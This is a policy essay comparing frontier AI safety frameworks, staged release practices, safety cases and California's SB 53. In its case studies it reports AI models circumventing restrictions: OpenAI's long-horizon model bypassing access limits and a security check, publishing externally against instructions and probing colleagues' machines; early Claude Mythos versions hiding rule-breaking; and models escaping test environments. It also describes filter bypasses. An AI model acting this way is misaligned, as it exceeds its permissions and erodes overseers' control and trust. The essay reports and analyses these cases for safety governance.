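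The framework describes the abilities at each level in some detail but is much vaguer about how good the safeguards must be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but complained that it generally does not say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because two honest reviewers could agree that a model is at the High level and still disagree about whether a filter that stops 99% of attacks is sufficient.

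OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. These conditions require more than pointing to competition, but part of the rule still depends on what rivals do.

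In the framework's second version, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to revise the text before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's safety practices now also cover stages other than launch. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, describes isolated environments for models during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment.

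### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its second framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, mainly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The new document sets a much lower bar for severe harm. Its definition covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 60 people would qualify, though it would fall far short of the thousands of casualties in the older definition. California's statute is slightly broader because it also counts serious injuries towards the 50.

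The bar for harm is now lower, but the bar for capability has mostly stayed the same. OpenAI now sorts models into three tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, the descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 repeat those of the earlier High and Critical levels almost word for word, and for cyberattacks they are nearly as close. A model that could help to kill 60 people but not thousands may therefore count as a systemic risk under the new definition without reaching a higher tier than before. The tiers do not give OpenAI an earlier warning of such a risk, though it can still respond because it also weighs the scale and probability of harm.

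The new framework also covers loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. At Tier 2, a model performs complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for self-improvement.

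If the residual risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions that might make them invalid. With that record, for example, a reviewer who had approved a model because it could not work unsupervised for more than an hour would know to reassess the risk when an update let it work for a day.

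### What other companies test, and when

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 companies. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. By its count, nine of the 12 set capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind has since updated its policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a thorough rewrite of the version METR examined.

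| Company | What it tests for | When it assesses a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Before each covered deployment, including major agents for internal use only |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, ability to evade oversight | Before the first external deployment, and again after a gain in capability that could undermine the earlier judgement |
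| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | In a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |
| Meta, as of December 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | On an early version of the model, with more tests if it performs well enough |
| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | During and after initial training, before deployment, and at least every six months |

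Weapons appear in every row, but the companies set different thresholds. Meta reserves its top level for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own was not unique. The next level down covers models that provide significant but not decisive help, and Meta says it will not release those unless it can reduce the risk to a moderate level. Microsoft aims to bring every model down to medium risk and says it will pause development and deployment if it cannot.

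Microsoft tests earliest, with its first check during the model's initial training. Google DeepMind ties its main assessment to external deployment and may skip it for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. If a model could help outsiders make weapons, the company requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to manage the risk from its own staff. For models that might evade oversight or automate AI research, it also reviews high-risk internal deployments.

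A few companies have tried to replace judgement with numbers. METR quotes a rule from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under which a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before deployment. Another rule required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test that pressures models to lie. Anyone can check such rules, which is an advantage, but a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass the second. Both rules also measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do, so a model with dangerous knowledge would pass the first if it usually refused to share it.

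Anthropic has had trouble setting a threshold for automated AI research. In its July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic illustrates the second condition with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

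Anthropic had to clarify even this definition. It decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools did much of the research but other sources of progress dwindled, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI's nearest equivalent requires a fivefold acceleration over 2024 that lasts several months. The baselines differ, but a company could plausibly meet Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's.

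### A gate under uncertainty: ASL-3 in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule this out. A model needed them if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them.

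Anthropic acted on an unclear result because its rules at the time, which METR quotes, required it to be confident that a model fell far enough below the threshold that the ordinary protections, ASL-2, remained appropriate. Its testers had to assume that attackers might steal the model or trick it into answering requests it would normally refuse, and to work with a version that lacked the usual safety training. If the rules had required proof of danger before the stronger protections applied, the same results would have allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 under ASL-2.

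ASL-3 covers both the use of a model and its theft. Anthropic now says the protections include classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways round the filters and maintains extra security controls. If the full protections had not been ready, the rules allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. If Anthropic could not do that either, it would have had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

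The gate therefore worked as intended, changing the terms of the release without preventing it. This is decent evidence that a rule written in advance can make a company apply costly safeguards without proof of danger. Anthropic counts the pressure its policy put on staff to finish such work as one of the policy's successes. But the safeguards were available when the company needed them, so the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done if they had been a year from ready.

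Anthropic also changed the rule in the same month that it first applied it. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the filters than from theft by one of a few capable employees. The argument is plausible, but the timing weakens the claim that rules fixed in advance are hard to bend. Defenders of such rules can reply that the change is in a public changelog, with reasons that outsiders can dispute, whereas nobody outside the company would have heard of a private decision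 on launch day.

Acting on "cannot rule out" made sense here because missing filters could contribute to a mass killing, while unnecessary ones only use some computing power and annoy biologists with legitimate questions. OpenAI also treats models as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that they are, as it did with Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The practice is harder to sustain at levels that require a company to stop development, because a false alarm could then make the company lose its position in the market.

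A capability test also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every new model does well on a set of tests, those tests can no longer rule anything out, and the protections become permanent. Anthropic now plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 in place, so the open question is whether models reach its next biological threshold. That threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. This is harder to test, partly because those same specialists are the people best able to judge the answers.

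### The harms that thresholds leave out

OpenAI's five criteria exclude most of what worries ordinary users. A slight drop in mood across a hundred million users, for example, may be too mild in each case to count as severe. The harm from a lender's model that refuses the wrong applicants is not new, since people and older software could already cause it. Critics object that a company can pass every capability test and still release a product that does a lot of harm.

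Persuasion is the most disputed omission. The first version of the Preparedness Framework tracked it, with a Critical level for content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, arguing that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, calls the argument "entirely unpersuasive", accepting that society has a part to play but denying that this excuses OpenAI.

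The 2026 framework covers manipulation again because the EU's code lists it as a systemic risk, but it sets no tiers for it. OpenAI says many of these risks are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", rather than through tests before release. It has a point about influence operations. A campaign may consist of thousands of posts that look harmless individually, and a company can recognise it only from the pattern of accounts and timing once the model is in use.

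Google DeepMind has decided to test for manipulation anyway. Its framework includes an exploratory level for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and a representative told Axios that the company's evaluations include studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Such studies can measure how far a conversation shifts someone's opinion in a laboratory, but not whether a campaign would change an election. They at least weaken the claim that manipulation can only be dealt with after release.

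Companies usually reply that their other policies cover the harms that thresholds omit. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI cites its rules for model behaviour, its studies of emotional wellbeing and its investigations of misuse. Google has wider responsibility practices alongside its framework. There is a good reason to keep these separate, since a committee that reviews minor harms such as rude answers alongside catastrophic ones such as pandemics may give too little time to the catastrophic ones.

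But the other policies, as the frameworks describe them, set no level of harm at which a release must stop. In METR's comparison, Cohere and NVIDIA include unlawful discrimination among their risks, but neither is among the nine companies with capability thresholds. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) for harm that is significant but less than severe, though so far these cover only CBRN weapons and models that might evade human control.

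The same method could be used for harms other than weapons. A company could decide now that it will not release a chatbot update if, in a month-long trial, the people who use it become lonelier than a comparison group by more than a stated amount. The company would have to choose that amount and defend it in public, which is harder than promising to monitor the problem.

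## The case for releasing in stages and correcting

Supporters of staged release would rather let a few people use a system, watch what happens, fix the faults and then let in more. They think no set of tests can anticipate real use, because testers have to guess what people will ask for, how long a session will last and what other software the system will reach, and some of those guesses will be wrong. A month-long trial of a chatbot update, with a comparison group and a rule for cancelling the launch, would be a small staged release.

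Rare failures strengthen the case for releasing in stages. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 sessions. A test of 1,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of showing the failure, whereas 300,000 sessions of ordinary use have about a 95% chance. A developer could run 300,000 tests instead, but they would help only if they resembled real sessions. For ordinary use to help, someone has to notice the failure.

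OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Mythos* that the model turned out to be harmless, but considers the caution reasonable given what people knew then. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the research on such decisions. Irene Solaiman placed releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open, with gradual release, hosted access and downloadable weights in between. Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which people use a model only through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and cut people off.

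### Access, monitoring and the decision to pause

The developer first has to decide who gets access. Anthropic's models can find security flaws in software, which helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic has therefore sorted security specialists into three tiers through its *Cyber Verification Program*. Organisations can apply for Defense Access, and so can individuals who prove their identity. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owners' permission. It allows up to 75 users and requires background checks. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight systems. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. No tier permits extortion or the mass destruction of data, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees a violation.

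The next decision is what to monitor. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, recommends tracking data leaks, odd patterns of refusal, signs that the agent is misusing its tools, and the time an intervention takes. It also recommends tracking changes in the mix of actions. If an agent that mostly reads files starts deleting them, the developer should rerun its stress tests, even if no single deletion broke a rule. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, because the records contain whatever they typed. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days by default, and says it logs human access to the records and does not train new models on them.

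A pause is easiest to enforce if the developer chose the trigger beforehand. The survey describes "canary" releases, in which a small share of users gets the new version and software returns them to the old one if, say, leaks exceed a set rate. Misuse is harder to measure as a rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each newly discovered way around a model's safeguards on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it requires, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not promise to withdraw the model.

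Finally, the developer turns the failure into a test by recreating the situation in which the model went wrong. Staff run the corrected model through the test and keep it for future models. They need to vary the details, because a model trained on one incident may learn to avoid only that incident.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI went through this whole cycle in 2026 with a general-purpose model designed to work unsupervised for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company let some of its staff use the model under monitoring.

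Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, staff had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. They had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way round the restrictions on outside access, then published the result.

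In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security check blocked the first attempt, so the model worked around the check and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so. Many safety controls judge one action at a time, which OpenAI concluded was inadequate. Each step in a long session can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

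OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured these behaviours. The company paused access and made four changes:

- It built new adversarial tests from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, since forgetting them was one source of the trouble.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole session, and can pause it and alert the user if the model seems to be getting round a limit.
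- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The replays were not exact, partly because the model does not act the same way each time. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

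An outsider might have graded the missed actions more harshly. In one, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but did no damage because the command timed out. OpenAI does not say how many cases it replayed or what share the new monitor caught.

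Still, the episode is strong evidence that tests miss important behaviour, since OpenAI had little reason to invent failures of its own evaluations. It is weaker evidence that monitoring catches what tests miss, because OpenAI can report only the failures it noticed. The company also found that improving the model's results on the incident-based tests made the model behave more safely in real use, as supporters of staged release would expect.

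Anthropic had a similar experience a few months earlier with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a small group had 24 hours to test the model for signs of misalignment before most staff could use it on internal systems. The group found no reason to stop, and wide use began on 24 February. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and changed the model's training in response. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. A few people testing for a day were unlikely to find behaviour that rare.

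### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic restricted the next stage because attackers could have used Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. In later testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an attack on a known Windows flaw, which leaves users very little time to install a fix.

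Anthropic's frontier safety framework did not require the restriction. The company concluded under that framework that catastrophic risks remained low, and its assessment covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Executives restricted the model on their own judgement. This counts in favour of staged release as a way to deal with dangers that the written rules omit, but no published rule would have stopped them from releasing the model without the restriction.

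Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised to publish within 90 days what it had learned. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. Before releasing a comparable model to the public, it intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous one.

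Access then widened, with one interruption:

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Defensive security work only |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, from over 15 countries | Each must first meet security requirements |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and existing partners (Mythos 5) | Fable 5 has filters for dangerous subjects; Mythos 5 has fewer |
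| 12 June | No customers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspends both after a US government order |
| 1 July | The public again, and a set of US organisations | Fable 5 has an additional filter |
| 6 October | Security specialists who qualify for one of three tiers | Identity checks and limits on use |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. If Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal way round the filters without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

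Anthropic moved to this stage surprisingly fast. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later it declared its safeguards robust enough and launched Fable 5. The work had been going on for months, and the earlier statement may have been out of date. But an outsider who relied on that statement would have expected a much longer wait, and Anthropic had not published a standard that the safeguards had to meet before access widened.

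The suspension three days later tested the option to withdraw. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its filters, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it shut out everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly and improve it before restoring access, but not that Anthropic would have withdrawn the model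 without an order, since it disputed the one it followed.

According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a handful of unauthorised people reportedly gained access during the restricted stage, on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They did not use the model for attacks. Each additional partner makes another leak more likely. The security executive David Lindner told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen, because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

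Quartz (2026) reports that lawmakers and others worried that smaller organisations would lose out if partners could not freely share the flaws they found, and that Anthropic changed its policy in May. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that the company widened access for defenders again in August and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers.

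According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Mythos model is available only to vetted organisations, while the public gets the same model with safeguards under the name Fable 5.2.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that developers learn from faults that harm the public. People in a drug trial consent after a doctor explains the risks, but a patient whose records an AI agent deletes never agreed to help test it. Even a quick correction comes after some people have used the faulty version, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Defenders can reply that the faults exist whether or not the release is gradual, and that a sudden launch would expose everyone to them at once. In the early stages, most of the risk also falls on employees and partners who know what they are using. This reply supports a staged release over a sudden one, but it is a weak argument against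 testing for another three months first. It also does little for bystanders, though a developer could at least promise to compensate them.

Some harms are also impossible to undo. OpenAI quickly closed the entry its model had posted on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model. Nobody was harmed, because the model had published a useful idea about training. If it had published someone's medical file, closing the entry would not have undone the disclosure either.

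Defenders of staged release answer that the early stages should exclude settings where mistakes are permanent. Anthropic urged its Mythos partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. This guards against accidents, which happen where the system is running, but not against a terrorist who needs the model's help only once. To address that danger, the developer has to test the model's capabilities before deciding how widely it can safely be released at first, and OpenAI itself still calls evaluations before deployment essential.

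Published weights present a similar difficulty because the developer cannot withdraw the copies or monitor their use. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests publishing research papers first, then offering hosted access, and releasing the weights last. The study adds that the weights should not be released until people understand the system's safety better. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that Elizabeth Seger and colleagues recommend against unrestricted release of the most capable models.

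A developer that releases a model in stages cannot make its competitors do the same. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Staged release may therefore only provide extra time, and its value depends on how people use that time. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months, but Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing them has become the bottleneck.

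Slow social effects are the hardest for staged release to catch. Monitoring software can count leaks and forbidden actions, but it will not record that a user has stopped phoning friends or that a junior doctor never learned to read a scan without help. The stages may also be too short. Fable 5 launched publicly only nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, so an effect that takes a year to develop could not have appeared in time.

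Defenders can point out that staged release at least makes such effects measurable. A company could extend a month-long loneliness trial to six months, giving the update to randomly chosen users and withholding it from the rest. A difference in loneliness between the two groups would be good evidence that the update caused it, whereas a launch to everyone would leave no comparison group. The company would have to delay the full release by six months, and users would have to agree to answer personal questions. The comparison would still miss changes that affect both groups, such as an employer's decision to stop hiring juniors because the software does their work.

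## The case for a written safety argument and an independent judge

In all the approaches described so far, the organisation that wants to launch a system also judges whether the system is ready. A Canadian department scores its own questionnaire. OpenAI decided which of its model's missed actions were minor. Anthropic decided that its own filters were robust enough for the public. These judgements may all have been correct, but the people who made them had reasons to hope for a particular answer, and outsiders could not check their reasoning.

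Supporters of safety cases propose that the developer should have to show in writing that the system is safe enough, so that missing or unclear evidence counts against the launch. They also propose that someone who gains nothing from the launch should decide whether the developer has succeeded. Each change is weak without the other. If only the writers' managers read the argument, it will probably convince them. An independent reviewer without a written argument has to search through test results for a reason to object, often in the last few days before a launch.

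As with self-scored forms, honest people can get this wrong, especially when they have a launch date to meet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed executives about security months before the company's models escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. People responsible for that schedule were badly placed to decide whether the employees were right.

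### A small safety case

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. It recommends that governments encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with any future regulation.

Suppose two radiologists at a hospital read every breast scan, and the hospital wants to replace one of them with cancer-detection software. The main claim of its safety argument is that the software and one radiologist will miss no larger a share of cancers than two radiologists do now, at this hospital and with its present scanners. Three sub-claims support it. The figures are invented.

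| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new pair misses no more cancers than two radiologists | On past scans with 300 cancers, the new pair missed 39 and two radiologists missed 45 | Future patients resemble past ones | A much higher miss rate among younger women |
| The radiologist will keep looking carefully at scans the software passes | In a pilot, staff slipped in 50 cancers falsely marked as clear, and the radiologist caught 46 | The workload stays as it was in the pilot | Radiologists reading faster after a year of relying on the software |
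| The hospital will notice within three months if results get worse | A monthly audit found a fault that engineers had introduced on purpose | Someone reads the audit | A supplier's update that changes the results without notice |

The last column lists what safety engineers call defeaters, facts that would undermine the argument even if all its evidence were accurate. The judge can start by checking for these, and the hospital can watch for them after launch.

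A good judge would immediately challenge the first row. The new pair missed 13% of the cancers and the two radiologists missed 15%, but with only 300 cancers, the new pair's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 17%, so the new pair may well be worse. The hospital could test more scans or defend the weaker claim that the new pair is at most slightly worse. The judge might also notice that none of the sub-claims covers days when the software is out of service.

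Each additional sub-claim that a safety argument depends on lowers the confidence it can support, even if every sub-claim is well supported. A judge who is 95% confident in each of the three sub-claims, and considers them independent, should be only about 86% confident that all three are true.

The same structure works for a frontier model. If a model may have crossed a capability threshold, the developer's main claim might be that its filters would stop an amateur from getting useful help with a biological weapon. The evidence is much poorer, though, because there are no records of AI-assisted attacks to check it against. The developer also has to assume that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test. Some specialists in conventional safety engineering propose rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI (Feakins, Habli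 and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Safety cases usually concern deployment, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) recommends structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In such a run, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the successful attempts. The model may already be writing code and using tools, so it can do damage long before anyone considers releasing it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

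*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes what the documents should cover. For the training itself, people and AI agents search for flawed tasks on which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and researchers track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. For containment, staff should keep attacking the isolated environment in which the model runs and the research systems around it to find weaknesses in both, and store tamper-proof records of what the model did.

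The remaining part is monitoring. Each high-priority alert has a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges it in time, the run pauses automatically. This may be the best rule in the guidelines, because the run doesn't continue when nobody is paying attention.

The review itself goes as follows:

1. The training team writes the safety argument.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
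3. Senior leaders review the argument. They include research heads or vice-presidents, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the argument, and auditors get enough access to check that it is valid.
5. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

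Giving each reviewer a veto is much stricter than taking a majority vote. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one will spot it about 88% of the time, but a majority will spot it only 50% of the time. In practice, the advantage is smaller because the reviewers work for the same company, read the same document and probably share some blind spots.

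The senior person in charge of a run is also directly responsible for the safety argument and for responding to any incident, and OpenAI makes this part of their performance appraisal. After a serious incident, OpenAI should publish its findings and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

These rules are sensible, but OpenAI was still implementing them when it published them, and as Bu describes them, they do not define how much risk is acceptable. The people with vetoes are senior OpenAI staff, and a head of research usually wants the next run to go ahead.

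### Independence inside a company

Banks and insurers have long tried to separate the people who take risks from the people who check them, an arrangement called the three lines of defence. At an AI company, the first line is the research and product teams, who create the risks and have to manage them every day. The second is the safety, security and compliance staff, who set rules and challenge the teams' judgements. The third is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else does what the company claims.

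Internal auditors are employees, but they normally report to a committee of the board, so the chief executive cannot easily suppress their findings. They do not usually approve products. At a frontier laboratory, an auditor with no expertise in biological weapons could choose ten model updates at random and check whether the required tests took place before launch, whether staff answered alerts on time and whether anyone changed a passing score after seeing the result.

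An early self-review at Anthropic suggests what such an audit might find. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several small failures to follow its own framework during the first year. It had completed one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing. Both conclusions may be right, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses. But because the company had missed the deadline it was extending, the change would be more convincing if an auditor had recommended it.

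In 2026 Anthropic also gave its staff more ways to report breaches of the framework, including a route for informal questions about possible breaches. The informal route helps because an employee who is unsure whether a rule applies may not want to start with a formal accusation.

Board committees have more authority than auditors but usually know less about the work. Directors meet occasionally and rely heavily on what managers show them. A dissent report could help a committee a good deal, because it would give directors a second account from someone who was looking for faults.

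OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a review body that has some of the qualities a judge needs. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is close to the work, but it can only recommend against a release, and the company's leadership may reject its advice. The September guidelines for training are stricter, because they allow a head of safety to veto a training run alone.

Anthropic's equivalent, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is more distant and more independent. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Since 29 April 2026, under version 3.2 of Anthropic's framework, the trust may request an outside review of the company's risk reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the trust must approve them, so the company can't appoint a lenient reviewer on its own. The company must also brief the trustees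 regularly.

The change did not give the trust a veto over releases. If a reviewer found a risk report badly wrong, the trustees could press the directors to act, and perhaps eventually replace some of them, but the model might already be on sale. Anthropic's arrangement is better designed to expose a poor argument than to stop a launch. OpenAI's advisory group sees the evidence before a launch, but its advice is not binding.

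### The European code and California's SB 53

Lawmakers in Europe and California have mostly let developers write their own safety rules and tried to give outsiders a way to check them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, since a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for such evaluators and found none. These exceptions are reasonable for a small company, but how much the commitment requires of a large one depends largely on how hard it has to search.

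California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it requires developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, and extends protections for whistleblowers. It also makes a company's published promises enforceable, so a developer that ignores its own framework can face legal action.

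In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. California's governor, who signed the bill, said that it "does a little, not enough".

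The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a more favourable account in November 2026. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that if policymakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, people may be seriously harmed in the meantime. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Under it, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims.

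How well this works depends on questions California has yet to settle, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters particularly to anyone who wants companies to argue that their models are safe. If a framework promises only "appropriate testing", a regulator can hardly prove a breach. A framework that names the tests and the passing scores gives the regulator something to check, but it also gives the company a reason to choose easy tests.

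Singer and colleagues do not think SB 53 is enough. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks, so weaknesses in California's version may spread.

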